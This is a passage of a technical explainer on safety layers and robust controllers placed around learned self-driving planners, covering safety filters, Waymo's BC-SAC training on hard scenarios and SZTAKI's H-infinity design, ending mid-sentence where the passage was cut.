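# Robust controllers as safety layers around learned driving planners

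## How a learned planner, a controller and a safety layer fit together

A learned planner is a machine-learned model that works out where a self-driving car should go next. Most planners output a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Some output steering and speed directly. Planners are usually trained on recorded driving, which contains few examples of situations such as a sudden cut-in by another car or a closed ramp. In those situations, a planner may propose a path that leaves the road or hits something. A safety layer is software between the planner and the actuators (steering, throttle and brakes) that accepts, changes or replaces the planner's output. Many safety layers use methods from robust control, a branch of control engineering that designs controllers to meet their specification under every disturbance and model error within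 a stated bound.

Engineers like this arrangement because it splits the work. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey of such layers across robotics, shows that a designer can in principle build the layer without knowing the planner's task, and train the planner without building safety into it. The strict version of this result requires an ideal layer, one that overrides only commands that would make a later failure unavoidable. Hsu, Hu and Fisac acknowledge that nobody can tractably compute this ideal layer for most robots of practical interest, so real layers intervene more than necessary or provide weaker guarantees.

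### One control cycle

*Safe Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Self Driving* (Coad, Qiao and Dolan, 2020) describes a small system with the usual order of parts. Perception software turns sensor data into a grid of free and occupied cells, each with a speed limit. A neural network trained by trial and error reads the grid and outputs a trajectory, here a list of points that each have two coordinates and a speed. A feedback loop called a tracking controller then makes the car follow the trajectory by computing steering, throttle and brake commands from the gap between the car's actual and planned positions.

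The car rarely drives a whole trajectory before the planner replaces it. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the tracking controller computes a sequence of commands from the planned points, applies only the first, and queries the planner again from the new position. The car may therefore follow a plan that covers several seconds for only a fraction of a second.

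A safety layer can come before or after the tracking controller. A layer placed before it works on trajectories, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the dominant output of planners that turn sensor data into a plan with one network. Software can test a trajectory for collisions and departures from the drivable area before the car follows it. A single steering command is much harder to judge, because its effect depends on the car's speed and on everything that happens afterward. Coad and colleagues argue that vetoing the next command would not work, because a car at speed cannot stop or swerve instantly.

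That objection applies to a layer that checks only one command ahead. But a layer placed after the tracking controller can also simulate several seconds of driving before it passes a command on. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that do this, and in its highway simulation the check ran every 0.05 seconds. Placing the layer after the controller also means that it checks the command the car will execute, including any error the controller has added.

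### Bad plans and bad tracking

A car 1.9 m wide driving along the exact centre of a 3.5 m lane has (3.5 − 1.9)/2 = 0.8 m of free road on each side. No controller follows a trajectory exactly, so some of that room must be reserved for tracking error. If engineers can show that the car never strays more than 0.3 m sideways from its trajectory, the planner may use the remaining 0.5 m, and any trajectory within 0.5 m of the lane centre will keep the car inside the lane. Control engineers call this subtraction constraint tightening. The strip extending 0.3 m to either side of the trajectory is a simple case of a tube, the region around a plan that the real car provably never leaves.

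A planning fault and a tracking fault can look the same to an observer but need different fixes. With the same numbers, if the planner draws a path 0.9 m from the lane centre, even a perfect tracking controller puts the side of the car 0.1 m over the line every time, so better tracking can't fix the fault. If the planner draws an acceptable path 0.4 m from the centre but a badly tuned controller strays a further 0.6 m outward, the car ends up 1.0 m from the centre and 0.2 m over the line. A better controller that brings the tracking error back to 0.3 m fixes this fully, because the car is then at most 0.7 m from the centre and stays inside the line.

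*CaRT* (Tsukamoto, Rivière and colleagues, 2023) builds this distinction into a two-stage design for groups of robots and spacecraft. The first stage ignores disturbances and changes the learned commands only as much as needed to make the trajectory safe. The second stage is a robust controller that keeps the vehicle close to that corrected trajectory despite disturbances. The paper contrasts this with a common design that tracks the learned trajectory and enforces safety in a single calculation. If the learned trajectory is unsafe, the tracking term in that calculation still steers towards it, and the safety term has to counteract the tracking term.

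*RAD-LAD* (2026) provides one measurement of how much tracking matters in practice. Its learned planner fell short of rival systems in ordinary traffic, so the researchers kept the planner and replaced the tracking controller, a linear-quadratic regulator (a standard feedback law that trades tracking error against control effort), with an iterative version. Performance rose by 4.07% in closed-loop tests, where each command changes the planner's next input. Only the controller changed, so the gain came from tracking. However, the result comes from regular driving and provides little evidence about rare situations, where the plan itself is more likely to be at fault.

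The two faults can also make each other worse. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, note that classical tracking controllers assume a smooth, drivable trajectory and a known vehicle model. They say learned planners provide neither, and that successive plans are inconsistent, speeds jump from point to point, and the far end of the plan is unreliable. Even a sound controller will track such a plan badly. Their remedy is to include the controller and the car's dynamics in the planner's training, which may produce more drivable plans but doesn't limit how bad a plan can be.

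### Accept, limit, reshape or replace

Suppose the planner proposes a path that drifts to 0.7 m from the lane centre when the tightened budget is 0.5 m. The safety layer cannot accept this path. It can limit the proposal by capping the offset at 0.5 m, reshape it by computing a new trajectory that stays close to the proposal and within the budget throughout, or replace it with a known safe plan, such as braking along the centre of the lane. Any step at which the layer changes the proposal is called an intervention. In designs that let only part of the learned output through, the component that decides how much is called the supervisor.

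Limiting takes little computation and is easy to analyse because it acts on a few numbers at a time, but clipping a path point by point can leave a kink that no car can follow. Reshaping avoids this by treating the trajectory as a whole, usually by optimising for the safe trajectory nearest to the proposed one. The result depends heavily on what the optimiser may change. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* found that violations of the car's motion limits cluster in the middle of learned plans, so its method moves the intermediate points and keeps the last one fixed. This should help a jerky plan with a sensible destination, but it cannot correct an unsafe endpoint.

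Coad and colleagues also look for the safe trajectory nearest to the planner's proposal, but the car drives the proposal unaltered if the largest gap between the two is below a tolerance, set at 0.5 in their experiments. The tolerance is meant to keep good paths that their coarse grid of safe options missed. But it also lets through proposals slightly outside the safe region, so the check doesn't guarantee safety even when the map of free space is perfect.

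Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared replacing an unsafe action with projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and with masking, which lets the learned system choose only among safe actions. All three methods kept the system safe in tests on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, which follows from the safety check if that check is sound. Replacement, the bluntest method, gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. Both tasks are small stabilisation problems without traffic, so the ranking may not carry over to driving.

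### Why obeying the constraints now is not enough

In the lane example, a car 0.7 m from the centre is still inside the line, but it may be drifting outwards at 1 m/s. If it can accelerate sideways by at most 2 m/s², stopping the drift takes 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m, so the car reaches 0.95 m and crosses the line by 0.15 m whatever the safety layer does. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that some states satisfy every constraint but lead unavoidably to a violation.

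A layer therefore has to keep the car inside a smaller region, the safe set, which contains only states from which it can keep the car within its constraints for all later time. The property that makes this possible is invariance: from every state in the set, some available command leads to another state in the set. Hsu and colleagues give a robust version, which amounts to

$$f(x,\pi(x),d)\in\Omega \quad \text{for all } x\in\Omega \text{ and all } d\in D, \qquad \text{with } \Omega\cap F=\varnothing.$$

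Here $x$ is the state of the car and its surroundings (position, speed, heading, nearby vehicles), $\pi$ is the rule the layer uses to choose a command, and $f$ is the model that predicts the state one step later. The disturbance $d$ represents all errors in the model, including those caused by wind gusts and worn tyres, and $D$ is the range of disturbances the designer has allowed for. Its size is the disturbance bound, the largest deviation between model and reality that the guarantee covers. $F$ is the set of failures, such as being off the road, and $\Omega$ is the safe set. If the car starts in $\Omega$, the condition ensures that it is still in $\Omega$ one step later, where the condition applies again, so checking a single step is enough to cover all future steps.

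With no disturbance, a car 0.7 m from the lane centre is in the safe set as long as its outward drift is below about 0.63 m/s, the speed it can lose in the last 0.1 m. This is easy to calculate because it involves only two variables. Realistic vehicle models have more, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the exact numerical method at six, while the car model in Kim and colleagues' highway simulation has eight. Most designs therefore either compute a smaller safe set or skip computing the set and prove in each cycle that the car is in it by finding one safe way to continue.

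### Something safe to drive instead

If a safety layer rejects a plan at 100 km/h, the car needs another plan to follow. Every safety layer therefore needs both a check and a safe trajectory generator, which supplies a trajectory or command that the layer can show to be safe under its assumptions. When the check used by Coad and colleagues finds no safe path, it raises an error for an emergency-stop module to handle, but their method does not establish that the car will stop before it reaches the obstacle.

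Model predictive shielding, one of the methods in the survey by Hsu and colleagues, closes that gap by testing a fallback before the car needs it. In each cycle, the layer simulates the car executing the planner's command for one step. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback, such as full braking in the lane, and checks that this brings the car to a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill. If the check succeeds, the layer passes the planner's command through. If it fails, the layer runs the fallback from the present state, which will work because an earlier cycle tested it. So if the layer has a safe option now, it will have one at every later step, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility.

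The argument has two preconditions, which *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) states for a similar stored fallback. The car must begin in a state from which the layer can certify a safe continuation. If the fallback is braking, the simulation must also cover more time than the car needs to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of 5 m/s², stopping takes four seconds, so a layer that simulates only three seconds ahead could not certify any continuation.

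The fallback's quality also determines how often the safety layer intervenes needlessly. Kim and colleagues simulated a car in a clear lane of a five-lane road, with a moving obstacle in the next lane and an empty lane beyond it. The fallback was a lane change to the empty lane. Two of the three methods began that lane change although the car could have driven on, and over five trials they left the original controller in charge only 67.5% and 60.8% of the time. Both based their safety checks on the fallback manoeuvre and took little account of the original plan. The third method, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the car can follow the original plan before it must switch, and it never intervened. Because the original controller was conventional and the situation easy, the result shows how often the methods intervene needlessly, not how well they correct a bad plan. Hsu and colleagues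 describe excess caution on real roads too, where prototype cars took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway.

### The conditions attached to every guarantee

Proofs about safety layers all show that the constraints hold if the state estimate, road geometry, vehicle model and disturbance bound are right. Hsu and colleagues treat these assumptions as part of the car's operational design domain, the circumstances it is designed to work in, and reject the complaint that such proofs promise absolute safety. Krasowski and colleagues allow the model to be simpler than the real car, as long as its predictions cover all possible safety-relevant behavior of the car and its surroundings.

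In the lane example, each condition affects how far from the lane centre the planner can safely plan. If the car misjudges its own position by up to 0.1 m, that distance shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.4 m. If the lane is really 3.3 m wide, it shrinks by another 0.1 m. A car 5 m long that points 2 degrees away from the lane direction sticks out almost 0.09 m further at the corners. If ice doubles the tracking error to 0.6 m, the safe distance falls to 0.2 m even when all the other conditions hold, but a safety layer that still assumes an error of 0.3 m keeps approving trajectories up to 0.5 m from the centre.

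These margins are about right for a motorway but generous for a side street. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses US road standards and the dimensions of production cars to set the sideways error allowed for a full-size car at 0.80 m on freeways and 0.42 m on local roads, where lanes are narrower and bends tighter. On a local road, a tracking error of 0.3 m would leave the planner 0.12 m of that allowance. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) argues that budgets based on lane geometry alone are far too restrictive, because a car can safely drift over the outermost line onto a wide shoulder. A layer that keeps the car within the painted lane can therefore be stricter than safety requires, and the designer chooses crossing which boundary counts as a failure.

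The conditions are hardest to meet when other drivers are involved, because no bound on their behaviour is both certain and useful. Hsu and colleagues distinguish robust guarantees, which cover every disturbance within the bound, from probabilistic ones, which permit failures at a small stated rate, and they warn that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare but critical events. For robust guarantees in traffic, Krasowski and colleagues observe that designers often weaken the specification to legal or passive safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by another road user does not count as a violation.

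## What training on rare scenarios fixes and what it leaves: Waymo's BC-SAC planner

A safety layer would have less to correct if the planner could handle rare scenarios. Planners usually learn by imitation, which means training a neural network to give a high probability to the action the human driver took in each recorded situation. Human drivers rarely come within centimetres of a kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer away from one.

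### How small errors compound

The car in the lane example has 0.8 m of free road on each side. At 10 m/s and pointing 2 degrees away from the lane direction, it drifts sideways at 0.35 m/s and crosses the line after about 2.3 seconds. A human driver would correct the heading almost without noticing. An imitation-trained planner has little data about cars in this position, so its next plan is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error, because each wrong plan takes the car further from anything in the recordings.

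Current planners still drive worse once their own errors take them off the human path. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six released driving models on 269 turns in simulators that reconstruct real streets. When one of them, garage, planned from positions the human driver had reached, its planned point two seconds ahead fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames inside junctions. This rose to 12% when it planned from positions its own driving had led to. Most of the harm came from heading errors. In tests on three planners, rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, in the direction each handled worse, made them fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

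Tests on recorded driving hide this problem. Four of the models produced a successful plan for 86–95% of turns on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans made at or near positions a human driver reached. When the same models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 9–68% of them, depending on the model and the simulator. Compounding error does not fully explain the problem, because errors also build up on straight roads, where most of the models steer back.

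### Imitation plus a penalty for crashing

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried to repair imitation by adding reinforcement learning, in which a planner drives in simulation and learns from a numerical reward. Their planner, developed at the self-driving company Waymo, is called BC-SAC, after behaviour cloning (the plain form of imitation described above) and soft actor-critic (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). It outputs steering and acceleration, and training maximises

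$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the planner, $s$ the traffic situation, $a$ the command, $R$ the reward and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of recordings of human driving. The first term averages over situations that the planner's own driving leads to, the second over situations in the recordings, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. Both terms guide the planner where recordings are plentiful, but only the reward guides it when the car has drifted into a situation that the recordings don't cover.

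Lu and colleagues maximise the first term using a second network, the critic, which estimates the total future reward of each command. Training shifts the planner towards commands with higher estimates, and an extra term keeps its commands varied. They ran eight of these updates for every imitation update.

Because imitation supplies the rest of the driving behaviour, the reward only has to cover safety. It is the sum of two penalties:

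$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d_{\text{object}}-1,\;0),\qquad R_{\text{off-road}}=\operatorname{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\;-2,\;0).$$

Here $d_{\text{object}}$ is the distance in metres from the car to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the nearest road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the penalty between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 m from a parked van and 0.7 m inside the road edge receives −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9 at that step. Penalties that grow as the car gets closer to a vehicle or the road edge worked better than a flat −1 for each failure, presumably because the planner can learn from them before it crashes.

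This reward discourages collisions without ruling them out. Touching another car incurs a penalty of 1 per step, which other reward terms can offset. The discount factor $\gamma$, set at 0.92, also gives little weight to distant danger. If a simulation step lasts one fifteenth of a second, the sampling interval of the recordings, a penalty one second ahead has 0.92¹⁵ ≈ 29% of its full weight, and one two seconds ahead has 8%. Lu and colleagues list making safety an explicit constraint as a future direction, and say their planner is compatible with a rule-based fallback layer.

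### Choosing the hard scenarios

The recordings cover more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. Most segments are uneventful. To find the others, Lu and colleagues used a classifier that predicts whether a Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment again in simulation. The classifier was trained on 5,600 segments that people had labelled dangerous and 80,000 labelled harmless.

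Lu and colleagues scored a separate batch of four million segments with this classifier and took the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%. The hardest 1% contained 40,000 training segments and 1,200 test segments, and the hardest 10% contained 400,000 and 19,000. They used difficulty as a proxy for rarity because they had no direct way to measure how unusual a scenario is. The proxy is imperfect because it gives low scores to scenarios that are rare but easy for the older planner, and to dangers that the classifier never learned to recognise.

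### Fewer failures, shorter journeys

A test segment counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road at any point. The table gives the percentage of segments failed, averaged over three training runs. MGAIL is a stronger form of imitation that lets the planner drive in simulation during training and rewards it for driving like a human. Route progress is the distance the planner covers relative to the human driver, measured on the general test set.

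| Method | Training segments | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | All | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| MGAIL | All | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| Plain imitation | Hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | Hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
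| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |
| Plain imitation | Hardest 1% | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.63 | 6.85 | 94.1 |
| MGAIL | Hardest 1% | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 3.79 | 93.1 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 1% | 3.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.38 | 75.0 |

On the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC trained on the hardest 10% failed in 2.59% of segments and MGAIL in 4.21%, which is the 38% reduction that Lu and colleagues advertise. Against plain imitation the reduction is 55%. Reinforcement learning without imitation did worse than BC-SAC, with 4.33% failures and only 71% route progress. On the general test set, however, MGAIL has slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC, so the advantage is confined to difficult situations. (The general test set comes from a different batch of recordings, which may be why BC-SAC fails more often there than on the supposedly harder sets.)

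Lu and colleagues do not give separate collision and off-road rates for the full test sets, but they sorted a small sample of 40 failures from each method by type. The counts therefore show the mix of failures, not how often they happen. BC-SAC left the road in two of its failures, against eight for MGAIL. The planner drove into another vehicle about equally often, at seven and eight, while side-swipes fell from 16 with MGAIL to eight with BC-SAC. BC-SAC had seven crashes after straying into another lane and MGAIL had none, which is consistent with BC-SAC's reward having no term for lanes.

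In the largest group of BC-SAC failures, 15 of the 40, another road user hit the car after it had departed from the recorded drive. The other road users in this simulation replay their recorded movements and cannot react, so some of these collisions are probably artefacts that a real driver might have avoided by braking. The same limitation can also make a planner look better than it is, because no simulated driver responds badly to what it does.

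Training only on hard cases made ordinary driving worse. When BC-SAC was trained on only the hardest 1% of segments instead of all of them, its failure rate on the general test set stayed at about 3.4%, but the planner became slow and its route progress fell from 95% to 75%. The same change raised plain imitation's failure rate from 4.35% to 6.85%. The much smaller size of the hardest-1% training set may explain part of the loss. Training on the hardest 10% gave the fewest failures for most methods and test sets. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major rise in failures.

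Later work supports combining imitation with reinforcement learning. *IGDrivSim* (2024) found that adding a small reinforcement term made imitation-trained planners safer on Waymo's public data when the planner saw only part of the scene. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) reduced collisions among simulated road users by fine-tuning their behaviour models with closed-loop reinforcement learning.

### Generating failures

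A classifier can find only the hard cases that appear in recordings, so some researchers generate more. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, simulated a car crossing a four-way intersection as a second vehicle approached. They trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step, to produce sequences of sensor errors that would cause a collision given the vehicles' current positions and speeds. A single network for all four directions of approach learned mainly from the direction with the most crashes and missed the others, so they trained a separate network for each direction.

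The original model takes 1,000 steps per sample, which is too slow for a moving car, so Wang and colleagues trained a one-step copy to use while driving. At each decision, the planner generates several possible failures, simulates the other vehicle's path in each, and picks the accelerations that maximize the smallest distance to any of those paths. The car crashed less often and arrived late less often than with the baseline, a simple rule-based controller.

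"Robust" in the title has a weaker meaning than it does in robust control. The planner considers only a sample of likely failures, each involving one other vehicle that follows a standard car-following formula, so the sample doesn't cover vehicles that behave differently. The models also cannot generate new failures once the cars are close to the intersection, so the planner reuses the last batch when the least time is left.

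### Post-training large driving models

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and produce both a trajectory and a verbal explanation. Developers train them on recordings and then improve them in a second stage called post-training. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. After fine-tuning on 700,000 clips with written explanations of the driving decision, the model left the road in 11% of simulated runs, compared with 17% after fine-tuning on trajectories alone. The test used 75 difficult 20-second scenarios, so the gain amounts to about five scenarios. To avoid rendering errors, the test also excluded events in which the car was more than 4 m from the recorded path, which may have removed some of the worst departures.

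NVIDIA then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The trajectory reward resembles BC-SAC's in that it favors closeness to the human path and penalizes collisions, and it also penalizes jerky motion. Rewarding the quality of the explanation and its consistency with the trajectory reduced the rate of close encounters with other road users from 6.9% to 6.2%, and adding the safety reward reduced it to 3.7%. These figures come from the most likely of six outputs generated for each recording, not from the 75 driving scenarios. NVIDIA chose training samples on which the model's ranking of outputs differed most from the reward's, and added a similar number of random samples to keep training stable. This mix avoids the narrow selection of training data that made BC-SAC slow.

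Other groups report gains of similar size. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the off-road rate from 24% to 12%, below the rate of two Alpamayo models re-run under the same conditions. Yet the model scored 0.37 against 0.45 for Alpamayo 1.5, where the score is usually defined as the number of kilometres driven between at-fault incidents. NVIDIA reports a score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 reconstructed scenes for the 34-billion-parameter successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, and 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5. Those ranges overlap, and Alpamayo 1.5 scores about three times as high in NVIDIA's tests as in the Qwen tests, so the score depends heavily on the scenes and settings.

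Letting the model drive during training addresses compounding error more directly. *RoaD* (2025) fine-tuned a planner on its own simulated drives and reduced collisions by 54%. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents a tool for reinforcement learning on such drives, because recordings alone don't capture the errors that build up. Gao and colleagues used DAgger, a related method in which a teacher labels the right action in every situation the planner's own driving leads to. They retrained 5% of a lane-keeping model's parameters, first on recordings and then with DAgger. The model's pass rate on turns rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second.

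They then tried to fix the remaining failures with recovery data, recordings in which the car begins away from its line and steers back to it. The retrained planner recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate deviations, against 14 for a control trained for just as long without the new data. But when it drove by itself, it passed no more turns than the control, and its own errors were about as frequent as before.

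### Why a low failure rate is not a bound

BC-SAC's best result on the hardest 1% still means about 31 failures in 1,200 segments. If a better planner had none, its true failure rate would be below about 3/1,200 = 0.25%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to independent scenarios drawn from the same source as the test set, so it gives no information about a particular closed ramp that resembles nothing in the recordings. Even in familiar traffic, the planner could still fail in up to about one of every 400 hard scenarios.

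Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, make the same objection to collecting more rare cases. Their planner tries to detect when its training data are too thin. It trains several models of how other road users move, each on a different random selection of the data, and judges every option by the worst outcome any model predicts. Where data are scarce, the models disagree, so the worst predicted outcome gets worse and the planner chooses a more cautious option. In simulation, it avoided collisions in rare cases without slowing down in common ones. However, models trained on overlapping data can agree and all be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that formally verified planners cover situations absent from the training data, but object that the strict constraints often make the car too cautious even in ordinary traffic, such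 as when following another vehicle.

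## A robust H-infinity controller that limits a learned driver: the SZTAKI experiments

A safety layer can avoid some of this caution by letting the learned system drive as long as its commands stay close to those of a conventional controller with known behaviour. Researchers at SZTAKI, the Institute for Computer Science and Control in Budapest, have built a series of driving systems that work this way. *Optimal Motion Design for Autonomous Vehicles With Learning Aided Robust Control* (Lelkó and Németh, 2024) gives the fullest account, with tests in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale car.

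The learned part of their system, which they call an agent, is much simpler than the planners in the previous section. It is a small neural network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. It receives the positions of five points, 0.5 m apart, on the centreline of a racetrack, and outputs a steering angle and a speed instead of a trajectory. There is no other traffic, and the aim is to finish each lap quickly.

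The agent learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its reward at each step was

$$R=\Delta p-A\,e^2-B\,\delta^2,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the progress along the centreline, $e$ the distance from it and $\delta$ the steering angle. The weights $A$ and $B$ set the driving style. In one comparison with $B=0$, an agent trained with $A=0.01$ cut the corners, strayed up to 0.75 m from the centreline and lapped in 12.5 s. With $A=30$, the agent stayed within 0.26 m and took 13.55 s. Very high weights backfire, because an agent that collects more penalties than progress does best by standing still. As with BC-SAC, a heavier penalty makes large errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

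### A bounded addition to a safe command

The safety layer runs a robust controller alongside the agent. The command that reaches the car is

$$u=u_R+\Delta_L,\qquad |\Delta_L|\le\Delta_{\max},$$

where $u_R$ is the robust controller's command and $\Delta_L$ is an addition that brings it closer to the agent's command $u_L$. Suppose that the robust controller outputs a steering angle of 1 degree, the agent outputs 6 degrees and the bound $\Delta_{\max}$ is 2 degrees. The layer can apply any angle from −1 to 3 degrees. The closest of these to 6 is 3, so the car steers 3 degrees. If the agent's output were 2.5 degrees, the layer would apply it without a change.

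A supervisor chooses the addition at every step by solving a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\Delta_L}\;(u_R+\Delta_L-u_L)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\Delta_L|\le\Delta_{\max},\quad e_T\le e_{\max}.$$

The second condition uses a model of the car to predict its distance $e_T$ from the centreline a short time ahead, and keeps that distance below a limit $e_{\max}$. If 3 degrees would take the car past the limit but 2.2 degrees would not, the car steers 2.2 degrees. If every angle from −1 to 3 degrees would break the limit, the supervisor treats this as an emergency and sets the addition to zero. The car then steers 1 degree, as the robust controller commands, and brakes as hard as it can.

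Lelkó and Németh call this a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear conditions that computers solve quickly. It has that form only if the supervisor approximates the predicted error with a linear function, because the car's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. To save time, the supervisor first checks whether the agent's command would keep the predicted error within the limit. If it would, the supervisor skips the optimisation and clips the command to the permitted range.

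This shortcut isn't always equivalent to the full problem, although Lelkó and Németh describe it that way. In the example, the check applies to 6 degrees, but the car steers only 3. If a sharp bend requires 6 degrees, steering only 3 may let the car run wide. Checking the clipped command as well would fix this.

### What H-infinity design guarantees

Lelkó and Németh design the robust controller with a two-wheel model of the car, which merges the left and right wheels of each axle into one. Its sideways and turning motion follow

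$$m\dot v_y=-C(\alpha_F+\alpha_R)-m v_x\dot\psi,\qquad \Theta\ddot\psi=-C(\alpha_F-\alpha_R)\tfrac{l}{2}.$$

Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds, $\dot\psi$ is the rate of turn, $m$ the mass, $\Theta$ the resistance to turning and $l$ the distance between the axles. The slip angles $\alpha_F$ and $\alpha_R$ measure the difference between where each tyre points and where it moves, and $C$ is the tyre stiffness. (The paper prints a plus sign in the last bracket, which would make the front and rear tyres turn the car in the same direction. This is presumably a misprint.)

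In this model, the sideways force of a tyre grows in proportion to its slip angle. Real tyres behave like this only until they near the limit of their grip, where the force levels off. The agent's training simulation includes this levelling-off, a lag in the steering, sensor noise and small changes in the car's parameters. The robust controller is designed without the levelling-off and the lag because the mathematics requires a linear model.

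H-infinity design compares the size of the errors with the size of the disturbances that cause them. In this case, the disturbances $w$ are changes in the reference path and the addition $\Delta_L$. The outputs $z$ that should stay small are the distance from the path and the steering angle. The H-infinity norm of the controlled car is the worst possible ratio between the two:

$$\|T\|_\infty=\sup_{w\neq0}\frac{\|z\|_2}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \|z\|_2^2=\int_0^\infty |z(t)|^2\,dt.$$

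Engineers call the integral the energy of the signal. A computer searches for a controller that keeps the ratio below a number $\gamma$, and the search also produces a matrix that proves the bound for every possible disturbance. Before the search, the designer scales each signal by weights based on how large a disturbance to expect and how much error to allow. The design then meets its specification if $\gamma$ is below 1.

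### Why the agent's internals do not matter

The proof treats the addition as a disturbance that can take any form within its bound, so it holds whether the addition comes from a good agent, a badly trained one or a software fault. The agent's command depends on the car's position, which depends on earlier commands, but the inequality still applies because it holds for every disturbance.

In an overview of the group's work, Németh and Gáspár point out that engineers can therefore use any type of learned controller in the same layer. The learned controller can even depend on outside data, because the robust controller uses only onboard measurements and still works if the car loses its internet connection.

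The bound also restricts a good agent. If a lorry blocks the lane and the agent steers 15 degrees to pass it, the layer in the example still applies only 3 degrees. The robust controller receives the reference path and the car's position relative to it but no information about obstacles, so on a closed ramp it would follow the centreline into the barrier.

In *Integration of Robust Control with Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Vehicle Motion*, the forerunner of the 2024 paper, Lelkó, Németh and colleagues (2023) claim that the combined system's minimum safety performance equals that of the robust controller. But while the combined system should do no worse than the robust controller does under the worst permitted addition, it may do worse than the robust controller driving alone. For example, if the car needs 1 degree of steering and the agent outputs −6 degrees, the layer applies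 −1 degree.

### The safe speed profile

The H-infinity proof covers only steering. For speed, Lelkó and Németh use a separate rule that limits the sideways acceleration in bends:

$$v_{\text{ref}}\le\min\left(v_{\max},\;\sqrt{a_{y,\max}/\kappa}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature of the centreline (one divided by the radius of the bend), and $a_{y,\max}$ is the largest sideways acceleration the tyres can provide. The safe speed on a bend with a radius of 50 m and a limit of 4 m/s² is √(4 × 50) ≈ 14.1 m/s, or 51 km/h. The centreline and these speeds form the layer's safe trajectory generator.

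This rule also supports the steering proof, because slower driving in bends keeps the tyres in the range where the linear model is accurate. However, the rule depends on a correct value for the available grip. If rain halves the grip to 2 m/s², the safe speed on the same bend drops to 10 m/s, and a layer that still allows 14.1 m/s would permit a speed that needs twice the available grip.

The formula also uses the curvature at only one point, so it does not start braking ahead of a bend. A car that approaches the 50 m bend at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² must start to slow down 20 m before it.

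The supervisor also applies a bounded addition to the speed, so the agent can raise it slightly. In the 2023 system, this addition was at most 0.3 m/s and the top speed was 2 m/s. Sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so driving a bend at 2.3 m/s instead of 2 m/s requires 32% more grip. The designer has to leave that much extra grip in reserve when choosing the acceleration limit.

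### What actually keeps the car on the track

An H-infinity norm bounds the energy of the error, but whether a car leaves the road depends on its peak error. A car with a root-mean-square error of 0.3 m over nine seconds could spend eight seconds exactly on the centreline and one second 0.9 m away from it. In the lane example, the side of the car would then be 0.1 m over the line.

Control engineers measure the effect on peaks with the peak-to-peak gain. For one disturbance and one error, this gain is at least as large as the H-infinity norm. It is finite for any stable linear system, so the linear model has a bound on the largest path error, but Lelkó and Németh do not calculate it.

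The calculation is easy for the simpler controller in a later paper. Lelkó and Németh (2025), in *Safe Robust Framework for Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Indoor Vehicles*, replace the H-infinity controller with one that steers in proportion to the path error $e$ and the heading error $\theta$:

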